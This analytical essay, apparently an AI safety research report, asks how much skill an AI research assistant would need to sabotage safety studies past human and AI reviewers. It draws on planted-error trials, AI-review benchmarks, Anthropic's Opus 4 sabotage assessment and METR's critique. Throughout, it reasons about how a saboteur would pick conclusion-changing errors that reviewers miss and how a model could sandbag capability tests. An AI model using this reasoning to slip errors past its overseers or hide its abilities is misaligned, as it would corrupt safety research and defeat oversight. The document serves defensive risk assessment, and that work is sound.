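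Most of those tokens would be drafts and intermediate reasoning, though, and nobody reads every thought of a human researcher either. If only one token in 1,000 ended up in a finished report, the agents would produce about ten times as much report text as the people could read. But checking takes much longer than reading. Suppose each agent finished one study a day, for a total of 70,000 a week. A thousand full-time reviewers could spend three hours each on about 13,000 of them, or 34 minutes each on all of them, which is too little time to review any study carefully.

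Lermen thinks people would also check less over time, and that they tend to stop double-checking after a few rounds in which the results hold up. Beck and colleagues found no such effect after three correct figures, but their participants had only ten figures to check and did not work with the system for months.

### Training on human approval

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from UK AISI, argues that the errors left in a model's work after training are mostly ones that people are bad at noticing. Developers train models partly on human approval, which makes the kinds of work people approve of more common. Training makes a kind of error rarer when reviewers notice it, but does nothing to discourage errors they miss and may even reward them. This argument does not depend on reviewers being lazy or short of time.

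Suppose a model's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training removes 72 of those 80 but none of the other 20. The work is now much better, with 28 errors, but reviewers still miss 20 of them. The share they catch has fallen from 80 per cent to 29 per cent. They may also trust the work more, because they seldom find anything wrong with it. The paper warns that training could also make errors harder to spot over time, in which case reviewers would miss more than 20.

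An AI could get errors past review in this way without planning to deceive anyone. These errors are not sabotage, because the AI isn't trying to make them, but they bear on how much skill sabotage takes. A saboteur needs to know what reviewers overlook, and a model might pick up some of this from training on approval. That training would not teach it which errors change a study's conclusion. In the example with 1,000 possible flaws, an AI that knew only what reviewers would notice succeeded less than 7 per cent of the time.

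The argument is also weaker when developers can train on something better than human approval, such as whether a program passes a test. The UK AISI paper is mainly about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test implies about a model's behaviour elsewhere. The paper says that, even on these tasks, many of the errors in current models' work are relatively easy to catch. It predicts that this will change as the tasks become harder to check, partly because AI agents may make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers therefore would not think to look for.

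### Spending time on the results that matter

Developers can review some studies more closely than others. Suppose AI produces 1,000 studies a week and a developer has 500 hours to review them, or half an hour each. If only ten will affect whether it releases a model, it can spend 20 hours on each of those and about 18 minutes on each of the rest. T would then be high where a false conclusion could do the most harm. On this reply, a shortage of review time matters much less than it would if every study got equal time, and the people who set the priorities can decide where the threshold is high.

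Reviewing only ten of the 1,000 studies works only if the developer can tell which ten matter and those ten do not depend on the other 990. An AI agent could choose them, but as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out, the developer would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which studies matter. Reviewing the chosen studies one at a time may not be enough either. The paper gives the example of ten studies that each suggest a new model has no hidden goals. If all ten share one mistaken assumption, together they are much weaker evidence than they seem, even if each is done competently and reports its own uncertainty honestly.

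Developers can also use AI to check AI. It doesn't get tired, and it can review work for longer than people have time to. InfoQ mentions one proposed change to Claude Code that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. AI also checks things that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One said that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code in which the AI reported a serious fault, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were basically wrong. Some of the scientists used another AI tool to check whether the AI reviewer was right.

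The benefits are less certain when people have to act on the AI's comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI reviews helped expert programmers find additional minor problems but did not help them find additional serious ones or save time. The reviews also changed where the programmers looked, so an AI reviewer with poor judgement could waste people's time instead of saving it.

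*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a better result from a trial with 72 physicians. All of them could consult ChatGPT on six cases, and its advice contained serious errors in three. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and a rating of its advice on each case, averaged from the verdicts of three AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Using different families is probably important, because copies of one model share the same training and may miss each other's errors.

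More time helps only a reviewer, human or AI, who understands the work. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between the time people spent and their accuracy. After adjusting for other differences between participants, they found that slower people missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Another hour with the table would probably not have helped someone who didn't understand the reporting rules.

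## The view that subtle sabotage demands a researcher's expertise

Beck's participants missed many errors because they did not understand the reporting rules. A careful reviewer understands the work and has hours to look for faults. Misleading someone like that may take about as much skill as doing the research properly. T would then be close to D under careful review, and an AI that could not yet replace researchers usually could not deceive a good reviewer either. Anthropic comes close to this view when it rates targeted sabotage of safety research as high in complexity.

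### What a saboteur has to get right

As in the example with 1,000 possible flaws, an assistant that wants to falsify the honesty study has to judge which flaws would change the answer and which of those the reviewer would notice. What the reviewer would notice depends on which mistakes researchers in the field have learned to expect.

The finished report must also be consistent. In an honest study, the totals, raw answers and training records agree automatically because they all come from the same events. If a result is false, the saboteur has to make them agree or hope that nobody compares them. Ten figures make 45 pairs to compare and twenty make 190, so the work of keeping a false report consistent can grow much faster than the report.

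Researchers catch errors using the same judgement a saboteur would need to hide them. They decide which steps to double-check, guess what a sceptical colleague will ask, and notice when a number doesn't fit. An AI that could do all this well enough to mislead an expert would seem to have much of an expert's skill.

The AI would also have to do all this reliably. If it gets each of the three judgements right 70 per cent of the time, and they are independent, it gets all three right only 34 per cent of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). It needs about 80 per cent on each to succeed more than half the time. A researcher can usually fix a mistake after a colleague points it out, but a saboteur may not get a second chance if the mistake looks deliberate. One could even argue that T is higher than D, since the false study has to look as good as a sound one and also survive a hostile reading despite containing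 a real fault.

This argument establishes that sabotage takes some of a researcher's skill, but not all of it. The judgements above are those of a good critic, and many people can find flaws in a study they couldn't have designed. Research also requires finding a question worth asking, getting an experiment to work and keeping a project on course for months.

The gap between T and D therefore depends largely on what is stopping an AI from replacing researchers. If it is a good critic but struggles to stay on track in long projects, T could be well below D even though sabotage takes real expertise. If its main weakness is poor judgement about evidence, it will probably reach T and D at about the same time.

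The point about consistency also applies mainly to made-up results. When someone ran the experiments but the weakness is in what they measured, the figures agree because they are real. The AI Scientist, for example, often reported whichever experiment scored best on the test data, so it could produce a misleading paper without inventing a number.

### Checking an answer and finding one

Checking work is often easier than producing it, so a reviewer may have an easier job than an equally skilled author. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but they could check in seconds that 83 and 97 do. If reviewing research were like this, a reviewer could catch a saboteur more skilled than themselves, and a developer would be fairly safe as long as its reviewers roughly kept up with its AI.

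Some research is like this, especially proofs that a computer can check. A reviewer can also run a program's tests, although they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Parts of the honesty study are easy to check. Training the two models may have taken days, but the reviewer can recount the honest answers in minutes if the raw data are genuine.

It is much harder to check whether the questions measure honesty. A model might have learned to recognise this style of question and answer it truthfully, while remaining as dishonest as before everywhere else. To judge whether that has happened, the reviewer has to work out what a better set of questions would contain, because the report doesn't show which ones are missing. That is most of the work of designing a set, and the reviewer has three hours to do it, whereas a human author would have had two weeks.

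The reviewer's advantage is therefore largest for proofs and tested code and smallest for judgements of design. But planning a study that looks reasonable to an expert and still gives the wrong answer the saboteur wants probably takes a good deal of understanding. For this kind of work, weak review lowers T while the difficulty of the subject raises it, and we cannot determine by general argument which effect is larger.

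### Data that researchers invented on request

Hartgerink and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, tested whether trained researchers can produce convincing false results. They asked researchers to invent data for well-known experiments, then used statistical tests to try to tell the invented data from real data.

The first study concerned anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Thirty-nine psychology researchers invented the averages and spreads for four anchoring experiments. They knew their data would be tested statistically, and the three whose data were hardest to detect won an extra $50. Hartgerink and colleagues compared the invented data with results from 36 laboratories that had run the experiments. The most successful tests identified 9 of the 39 invented sets without wrongly flagging any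 real ones, which left 30 (77 per cent) undetected.

Researchers did much worse in the second study, which used the Stroop task. In this task people name the colour a word is printed in, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. Twenty-eight researchers each invented results for 25 participants, with a bonus of 100 euros for the best three sets. In 25 of the 28 sets, the effect size fell outside the range found by 21 real laboratories, usually because it was too large. Given a random pair of one real and one invented set, a combination of several tests could identify the invented one about 96 per cent of the time.

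Each researcher had to invent 32 numbers in the first study and 100 in the second. The difference in detection fits the idea that a longer false account is harder to keep consistent. But the studies also differed in the effect, the payment and the participants, so we can't be sure that length was the reason.

It is also unclear how much expertise helped. Hartgerink and colleagues invited 80 researchers who had published on the Stroop task, but only two took part. Most of the other participants came from psychology departments at Dutch universities. The study had no comparison group of non-scientists, so although its results show that research training is often not enough to fabricate data successfully, they don't show whether people without that training would do worse. Some of the difficulty may also come from how poorly humans imitate chance, a weakness an AI might not share.

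The tests compared the invented data with real data on the same effect, which many reviewers cannot do. Without that comparison, the combined test in the second study would have flagged every set as invented, including all 21 real ones. A reviewer of the honesty study has no earlier results to use for comparison, since nobody has tried the new training method before. Repeating the experiment would provide some, but it might take longer than the review.

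If few data sets are invented, even a very good test can produce mostly false alarms. Hartgerink and colleagues advise against applying their tests widely or automatically and recommend comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic. The experiments therefore best support the expertise view when the subject is well studied and the reviewer already has a reason to look closely.

### ByteDance and Stuxnet

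A case at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, comes closer to AI research. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had confirmed dismissing an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models. According to SHINE's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, an internal memo alleged he had tampered with code between June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan. The company said he had disrupted only one research project, in its commercial technology team, and that rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were grossly exaggerated.

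The intern, Tian Keyu, was an unusually able researcher. TechNode's *Sued ex-intern from ByteDance reportedly wins an award* (2024) names him as lead author of a paper on image generation that won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He wrote it with colleagues in the same part of ByteDance.

Tian's own account makes the act sound simple. According to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese summary of his October 2026 interview with Bloomberg, he admitted doing wrong but said he had shut down a program that another intern was running. He said he wanted to free computing power for other researchers. A court found that he had breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and stripped him of all his wages.

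On that account, anyone with the same access could have done it. ByteDance's account of altered code might imply more skill, but nothing in the public reports shows how subtle the alterations were. Neither account suggests that Tian wanted a project to reach a false conclusion. Tian was an expert, but the case is poor evidence that the interference required one. His three years at the company may have mattered more than his expertise, because they gave him access and presumably some trust, as Bhrigu's position in the Michigan laboratory did.

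Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is much better evidence that some sabotage requires deep knowledge of its target. Security researchers discovered it in 2010 and later found that a version had existed by 2007, so the operation probably went unrecognised for about three years. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has admitted responsibility. Building it required detailed knowledge of both the plant's equipment and computer security, which few organisations could have combined.

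However, Stuxnet's makers had to get into a closed and guarded plant from outside, whereas the developer gives an AI research assistant access to the code and data. Stuxnet also damaged machines and did not lead anyone to a false scientific conclusion. It supports the general idea that prolonged, hidden sabotage of a complicated system can take great expertise, but it is weak evidence of how much expertise an insider would need to mislead a reviewer.

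Like the Michigan case, these cases are on record only because somebody discovered them, so the crude ones do not refute the expertise view. But simple sabotage may also be missing from the record, because colleagues mistook it for error and never investigated, as Ross's colleagues nearly did. The recorded cases therefore do not show how much skill undetected sabotage took.

Many cases of fraud may be unknown. In surveys, about 2 per cent of researchers admit to having fabricated or falsified data at least once. That would be 6,000 of the roughly 300,000 researchers in the United States and the Netherlands, where only about a dozen cases come to light each year. Hartgerink's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters knew which data sets were false. The experiments therefore deserve more weight than the individual cases, even though the rewards were small and nobody's career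 was at stake.

### Inability as a reason to trust a system

If subtle sabotage takes a researcher's skill, inability arguments become more plausible. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out an early version of them. By scheming, they mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They break the risk from scheming into three parts:

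P(harm from scheming) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(harm, if it does).

Suppose the three probabilities are 50 per cent, 10 per cent and 2 per cent, which gives an overall risk of 0.1 per cent. A developer can argue that the first probability is very low because the AI cannot reason well enough about its own situation to scheme, which Balesni and colleagues call "scheming inability". Or it can argue that the last is very low because the AI could not do serious harm even if it tried, which they call "harm inability". When they wrote, the best public agents could work alone on tasks that take a person up to about 30 minutes. They acknowledged that nobody had yet confidently met many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

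Their list of possible harms includes both sabotaging safety research and developing a new pathogen, but the expertise view applies differently to each. Making a pathogen takes scientific skill whether or not anyone is watching. An AI without that skill cannot do it, so harm inability is at least the right kind of argument for this harm.

The proposal's example of an unacceptable outcome in research is a significant delay to work on aligning or controlling AI. Harm inability requires that the AI could not cause such a delay even if nobody tried to prevent it. The expertise view doesn't support such a strong claim, because it holds only that careful reviewers are hard to fool. If nobody reviewed the work, slow or careless research might be enough to cause the delay. A developer who relies on the expertise view must therefore have an AI of limited skill and also review its work carefully. That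 is closer to a third argument in the proposal, "harm control", which holds that safeguards would stop the AI even if it tried to get around them.

Anthropic (2025) cited both limited skill and safeguards in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4. It argued that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. Opus 4 often made clear errors on such tasks even in software, where Anthropic had tried hardest to get good performance from it. It also made basic mistakes, such as getting two- or three-digit arithmetic wrong.

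Anthropic also argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks, even when told to, and that if it tried something as difficult as sabotaging an experiment, it would fail visibly often enough for people to notice. A handful of unambiguous attempts could lead Anthropic to withdraw the model from important work, alter it heavily or monitor it much more closely. In Anthropic's tests of research sandbagging, the model's attempts were generally either obvious often enough to catch or left the work adequate, though the company was not confident that the tests had shown the model's full ability.

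This applies the reliability argument to a real system, and it was reasonable for Opus 4. But unreliability can also hide sabotage. Anthropic's argument depends on the failures being unambiguous, and when a model constantly makes basic mistakes, its users have an innocent explanation for many of those failures.

The argument is also much stronger for some harms than for others. Anthropic thought that a model needed little skill to leak confidential documents. It considered leaks the route to harm it was least able to rule out, but also the one furthest from direct catastrophe. But it counted Opus 4's limited ability as a direct obstacle to the model copying itself to outside computers and operating there independently.

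Only some research sabotage requires expertise. In Anthropic's assessment of targeted sabotage, the model's limited abilities mattered mainly because they made monitoring more likely to work. For diffuse sandbagging, which needs only simple acts, Anthropic relied more on the model's apparent lack of motive and on the people involved in all critical work. A model that cannot steer a study to a false conclusion may therefore still be able to slow safety research.

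METR agreed with Anthropic's claim about reliability and mostly agreed with its claim about covering tracks. METR thought that even if Opus 4 could reliably do hour-long software tasks, it would probably still fall far short of the general ability needed to pose a sabotage risk. This supports the view that T is high, although METR was considering every route to catastrophe, not only research sabotage.

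METR was less sure that a model's poor test results always reflect real weakness. Anthropic had argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be unreliable, because people would then use it less and give it less access. METR replied that a model with harmful aims might want to hide its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity, or to mislead researchers about how quickly AI was improving. An inability argument depends on tests of what the AI can do, so hiding abilities on those tests (sandbagging) would undermine it. Anthropic had other reasons to trust its results, including its efforts to train Opus 4 to be reliable and the gradual improvement from one model to the next. But METR thought Anthropic had not given enough detail about that training to show that sandbagging on complex tasks would be difficult.

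METR also thought that Anthropic paid too little attention to how an AI might steer safety work, as opposed to carrying it out. An assistant could influence which projects a team takes on as well as how an experiment turns out. The fabrication experiments have no bearing on this, since bad advice about what to study next involves no false data and need not lead any single study to a wrong conclusion. It is an open question whether giving such advice convincingly takes a researcher's expertise, but a reviewer's advantage is smallest in judgements of this kind, about what to study.

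METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low, but its most important objection for the expertise view was that Anthropic had not explained how it decided that targeted research sabotage was highly complex. The steps required probably depend on a company's precautions, and METR thought such sabotage might be within reach of current systems "if no precautions were taken at all". A rating of "high complexity" is then partly a judgement about the quality of Anthropic's own checks, and a company that checked its research less carefully could not assume that the same model lacked the skill to mislead it.

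## How many errors careful reviewers find

METR's objection depends on how good a company's checks are. An AI probably needs close to a researcher's skill to get a false conclusion past careful reviewers if they catch nearly every serious error, but it may need much less if they miss most of them. The best evidence comes from planted-error trials. Medical journals ran many of the early ones because their editors wanted to know how well peer review works.

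### Errors planted in medical papers

In the 1990s Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the BMJ, a leading medical journal, was about to publish and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. According to their summary in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*, the median reviewer commented on two of the eight, and nobody commented on more than five. Richard Smith, the journal's editor, added in *Peer review* (1997) that 16 per cent found no weaknesses. He wrote that one could read the result as showing that peer review "does not work".

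Godlee mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses they found. This fits the cautious reading of Huber and colleagues' experiment with a Nobel laureate's name, that reputation affects how people judge faults more than how many they see. Godlee's reviewers who didn't know they were in a study did about as well as the others, so ordinary reviews are probably not much more careless than the ones in these trials.

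In 1998 Baxt and colleagues reported a similar result from emergency medicine. They sent 262 reviewers a manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68 per cent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusion. The second figure is more worrying for a developer, who mostly wants to know whether the conclusion is true.

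*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest trial, which sent 607 BMJ reviewers the same three papers, one after another. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 per cent. They did worse on the minor errors, finding about one in five, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers also varied a good deal. For the first paper, the standard deviation was 1.9 major errors, compared with an average of 2.58.

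Some errors were much easier to find than others. In all three papers, reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, which can make the whole comparison unreliable. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, but fewer than 40 per cent of the rest did. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of a study. In the honesty study, a comparable error might be leaving out several earlier methods of the same type that had failed.

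One explanation is that reviewers look for the faults they have learned to expect. Anyone who has studied clinical trials knows to check for biased randomisation. AI safety research is much younger and has fewer standard faults to check for, so its reviewers may have less guidance. Schroter and colleagues did not test this explanation, though, and randomisation may just be easier to check than context.

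### Counting errors and stopping a bad paper

The number of errors a reviewer lists can understate what they would have caught. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer in a BMJ experiment recalled naming three fatal flaws, saying that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offering to look more closely if the journal wanted a fuller list. That reviewer would score three out of eight, but the journal had enough to reject the paper. Houghton makes the same point about Schroter's trial and adds that some reviewers may not have been familiar with the kind of medical trial the papers described.

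The trials can also make review look more protective than it is, because each paper had so many errors. Suppose a reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing each major error, and that noticing one makes no difference to noticing another. With nine major errors in a paper, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.96.

A sabotaged study might have only one error. It would then pass that reviewer 70 per cent of the time, well above the one-half used to define the skill threshold. Adding a second such reviewer, working independently, would reduce its chance of passing to about even (0.7², or 49 per cent), and a third would reduce it to 34 per cent.

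The reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent, because an error that is hard for one person to see is often hard for others. A little evidence suggests that many readers can find far more errors than a few do. In one experiment, 260 people, from medical students to professors, looked for contradictions in the tables and figures of a published article about a medical trial. Together they found 39, even though the article had already passed any review its journal gave it.

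### Training reviewers

Giving reviewers half a day's training seems to do little to raise the skill an AI would need to avoid being caught. Schroter and colleagues gave some of their reviewers face-to-face training and others a self-study package, and concluded that short training has only a slight effect on finding errors. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials with evidence up to April 2022, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average, while untrained ones found 2.7. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, takes this estimate from a single trial and rates its certainty as low. According to a summary of the BMJ work on ASAPbio's website, the small benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training.

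These were short courses for people who already reviewed papers, so the results do not show that expertise is useless. Another team at the 1997 congress found that editors gave slightly higher marks, by a quarter of a standard deviation, to reviews by people with training in epidemiology or statistics. Those marks were for overall quality, not for errors found. It seems that several years of relevant study improve reviews somewhat and that an afternoon of training does very little. A developer that wants better reviews soon would probably do better to add reviewers, or give them the means to repeat experiments, than to send them on a course.

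### Colleagues who can see the code and data

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that reviewers in the BMJ trial spent an average of nearly two hours on a paper, whether or not they had received training. The standard deviation was more than an hour, so some must have been much quicker. Still, the average is not far from the three hours that the reviewer of the honesty study has, so lack of time was not the obvious problem. Many of the BMJ's reviewers come close to the definition of a careful reviewer in skill and time, although they may have read the papers to judge their merit and not mainly to find faults.

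The bigger difference is that a journal reviewer sees only the paper. A colleague at an AI company can count the honest answers again, rerun the code, check which experiments the assistant left out, and ask why it chose those questions. These checks can reveal faults that aren't visible in the report. The AI reviewer that Luo and colleagues tested did much better once it could see the logs and code as well as the paper. A colleague also has a stake in whether the report is right, because a favorable one will lead the developer to use the training method.

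But access to code and data would not have helped with many of the errors planted in the medical trials, because anyone who knew what to look for could have seen them in the papers. Reviewers who overlook an error in a paper may also overlook it in the code, which takes longer to read. Colleagues may also share the author's assumptions or like the author, whereas a journal can choose a reviewer who does not know the author. The figure of 30 per cent is probably still too low for a careful colleague with code and data, but we do not know by how much.

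Shenoy and colleagues gave human auditors this kind of access as well as AI help, and the auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research. But the saboteur was a human expert who already knew the true results, so the study does not show that less skill would be enough.

### Errors in published AI papers

Planted errors may differ from the errors researchers make themselves, so it would be useful to know how many real errors reach publication. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses language models to count the errors in published AI papers. Any real error the models find is one that the authors did not notice and peer review did not remove.

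Such counts need care for two reasons. First, language models report errors that don't exist, so someone has to check what they flag, which can take expertise. *To Err Is Human* thanks a colleague for discussing whether several proofs in its examples were correct. Second, a wrong sign in a formula or a wrong number in a table may not change the paper's conclusion. In the earlier example, a count of all errors would combine the 700 flaws that change nothing important with the 50 that are both harmful and hard to see.

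Honest researchers get errors past reviewers by accident, which takes no skill at deception. But a saboteur needs an error that leads to a particular conclusion, and a count of accidental errors does not show how hard such an error is to produce.

### How well AI finds errors

AI systems can now do much of this checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The errors ranged from wrong statistics to unjustified claims about cause and effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and Reviewer3, one of the commercial tools, found the fewest, 30. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

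These scores can't be compared directly with the BMJ reviewers' much lower 30 per cent, because the papers came from different fields and nobody gave Litvak's papers to human reviewers. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 on each, and a person who made that many would probably find more errors too.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) got a very similar result from a wider range of subjects in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. The errors were altered mathematics, false claims, faulty reasoning, and mistakes in the design or analysis of experiments. The best combination of model and set-up, which used GPT-5.5, found 71.6 per cent of them, while the weakest model in the same set-up found 33 per cent.

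Part of the success came from how the system organised the review. GPT-5.5 found 59.8 per cent of the errors when it read a whole paper and listed its problems in one go. The better result came from OpenAIReview, a free system that takes a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims, which helps the model detect when a later passage contradicts an earlier one. The improvement was larger for errors in the text than for errors in the formulas. For faulty reasoning, the share found rose from 36.8 to 68.4 per cent. A developer can therefore make its AI reviewers noticeably better without a better model.

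Different models also find different errors. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested found 83.3 per cent of the errors between them, and all of Litvak's systems together found 93 of his 100. Running the same model three times did not help in Litvak's tests, so the gain seems to come from using different reviewers, not just more reviews.

Even so, the systems missed some of the same errors. Seven of the 100 errors escaped all eleven set-ups in Litvak's main results. If the set-ups had missed errors independently, and all the errors had been equally hard to find, the chance of any given error escaping them all would have been about 1 in 6,500. In all seven cases, Litvak had removed information from a paper instead of adding a mistake. In one, he had cut the statement that the authors had reported everything they measured, and no system asked whether they had. Litvak thinks a careful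 reviewer certainly would have asked, but he did not test this on people, and the medical trials give some reason to doubt it.

We also do not know how many of the AI systems' comments were wrong. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and found 71 planted errors, so at most a small share of its comments can have been about those errors. The others may have been about real faults already in the papers, or about no real fault. Litvak did not measure this, and he did not check all 100 planted errors by hand, so a few of those may be wrong as well. Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence from a public version of OpenAIReview, which had produced 1,360 reviews. Users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them, but most of the complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

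False alarms matter because a person has to deal with them. GPT-5.5 cost Litvak only about 30 cents a paper, so a developer could have it review 1,000 studies for about $300. At 51 comments a study, it would produce about 51,000 comments. If a researcher needed five minutes to check each comment, checking them all would take more than 4,200 hours. That is over four hours a study, longer than the three-hour review the comments were supposed to help with. The developer could look only at the comments the AI rated most serious, but would then depend on the AI's judgement of seriousness. A reviewer who tends to defer to automated advice might also pay less attention to anything the AI had not mentioned.

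Good papers get comments too, so the presence of comments is weak evidence that a paper is flawed. Nguyen and colleagues compared papers that had won awards, high marks or many citations with papers that had done badly. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview made an average of about 16 comments on the better papers and 22 on the weaker ones. If you picked one paper from each group at random, the weaker paper would have more comments 83 per cent of the time. Comment counts can help in deciding which studies to read first, but they would be poor grounds for accusing anyone of sabotage.

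### A review of 1,000 projects

Suppose an AI carries out 1,000 research projects and sabotages 10 of them. A review flags half of the sabotaged projects and 10 per cent of the honest ones:

- sabotaged projects flagged: 10 × 0.5 = 5
- honest projects flagged: 990 × 0.1 = 99.

The developer now has 104 flagged projects, and fewer than 5 per cent of them are sabotaged. In the earlier example, the review caught 80 per cent of sabotaged studies, and still fewer than 8 per cent of its flags were correct. Catching more of the sabotage therefore makes flags only slightly more reliable, whereas reducing false alarms would help much more. For most of the flags to be correct, the review would have to flag fewer than 5 of the 990 honest projects, or about 0.5 per cent of them instead of 10 per cent.

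Adding a second review involves the same trade-off. Suppose an independent team with the same error rates reviews the 104 flagged projects, and the developer acts only when both teams flag a project. On average, both teams flag 2.5 sabotaged projects and about 10 honest ones, so 20 per cent of the projects they both flag are sabotaged, but the developer misses three-quarters of the sabotage. If both teams instead review every project and the developer acts when either flags one, it catches an average of 7.5 of the 10 sabotaged projects but has to investigate 188 honest ones.

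These figures are less bleak than they look, because a developer can correct a flaw without knowing whether it was deliberate. Many of the 99 honest projects may also contain real mistakes, in which case reviewing them is not a waste of time. The low base rate mainly makes it hard to tell whether a flaw was deliberate, although people also tend to miss things they rarely see.

Attribution matters more for the five sabotaged projects that the review did not flag. They are among the 896 that passed, of which only about one in 180 is sabotaged, so nobody has a reason to look at them again. The developer will go on relying on these five unless it recognises one of the flagged flaws as deliberate or later work shows that something is wrong.

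The harm from the five missed projects depends on whether they include any of the few that the developer will base large decisions on. Five wrong answers about how to make training slightly cheaper might matter less than one wrong answer about whether the developer's next model is honest.

### From missed errors to the skill threshold

The planted-error trials measure what reviewers miss, but don't show how much skill it takes to make errors they would miss. In Godlee's trial, researchers who knew medical publishing well chose the weaknesses and inserted them into a paper that competent authors had written and the BMJ had accepted. A clumsy assistant that carried out a whole study by itself would have neither advantage.

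Litvak's work gives some support to the view that subtle errors take expertise. He chose psychology because he knew it best, and he had Claude's help, but his first errors were so basic that the AI models found them easily and the test was useless. He needed several rounds to produce errors that were hard enough, and each time he could see which ones the models had caught. A saboteur would not normally get that feedback. However, Litvak was trying to make a good test for strong AI reviewers, and a tired human reviewer might have missed many of his basic errors.

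In a simple model, let c be the chance that an error the AI introduces would lead to the intended false conclusion, and m the chance that reviewers miss such an error. If the two are independent, the sabotage succeeds with probability c × m. The AI passes the skill threshold when this is more than one-half.

With one reviewer like those at the BMJ, m is about 0.7, so the AI needs c to be above 0.71. This means it has to be right about what would change the conclusion at least five times in seven, but it does not have to know anything about what reviewers notice. If it introduced errors roughly at random, and one in five produced the conclusion it wanted, it would succeed only 14 per cent of the time, even though the reviewer misses most errors.

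If a better review brings m down to 0.4, the AI fails more often than not even when c is 1. It can pass the threshold only if it also knows which errors this review is likely to miss. Understanding the study may therefore be enough when reviewers miss more than half of serious errors, but when they miss less than half, the AI has to understand the reviewers too, which is much closer to what the expertise view describes.

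On the medical figures, a single reviewer clearly misses too many errors to meet that threshold, and a pair of reviewers roughly meets it. The pooled AI systems missed only 7 per cent of errors in Litvak's tests and about 17 per cent in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Both rates are well within the threshold, provided that people can sort the real errors from the false alarms. However, these figures are averages over many kinds of error. An error that changes the main conclusion may be easier to notice than most because it produces a surprising result, or harder because it produces the result everyone hoped for.

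The evidence on missed errors therefore supports the view that review determines how much skill sabotage takes, at least when the review is one person reading a report for two hours. It is much weaker support for the idea that sabotage takes little skill, because none of these trials measured c, which may be low for an AI that does not understand the study. In the honesty study, an assistant that could get almost any single error past its reviewer would still have to know which error would make a useless training method appear to work.

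## Whether a saboteur must know the right answer first

An assistant needs some idea of what an honest study would find before it can know which error would make a useless training method appear to work. If the method does not improve anything, the error has to create an apparent improvement. If the method already works, the error is pointless. If the method makes models less honest, the error may be too small to hide that.

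A saboteur can slow a study down without any idea of the result, but it seems to need a good idea of the result to steer the study to a chosen false conclusion. Honest researchers don't need to know the answer in advance, because they run the study to find out. The skill threshold T for targeted sabotage could therefore be higher than D, the skill needed to do the research well.

### What each aim requires

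An assistant that only wants to make the honesty study slower or worse does not need to know whether the method works, because the developer loses the same amount of time either way. This fits the view that spoiling research is easier than doing it. But delay alone does not meet the skill threshold T, which requires a changed conclusion, so an AI well below T can still do this harm.

Producing an inconclusive result takes a little more knowledge, because larger effects are easier to detect. Suppose the method raised the share of honest answers from 70 to 80 per cent. A test with 1,000 questions for each model would almost certainly detect the improvement, but a test with 100 would detect it less than 40 per cent of the time. If the method raised the share to 95 per cent, 100 questions would be plenty. To leave the question open, an assistant therefore needs a rough idea of the effect's size,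 but it doesn't need to know whether the method helps or harms.

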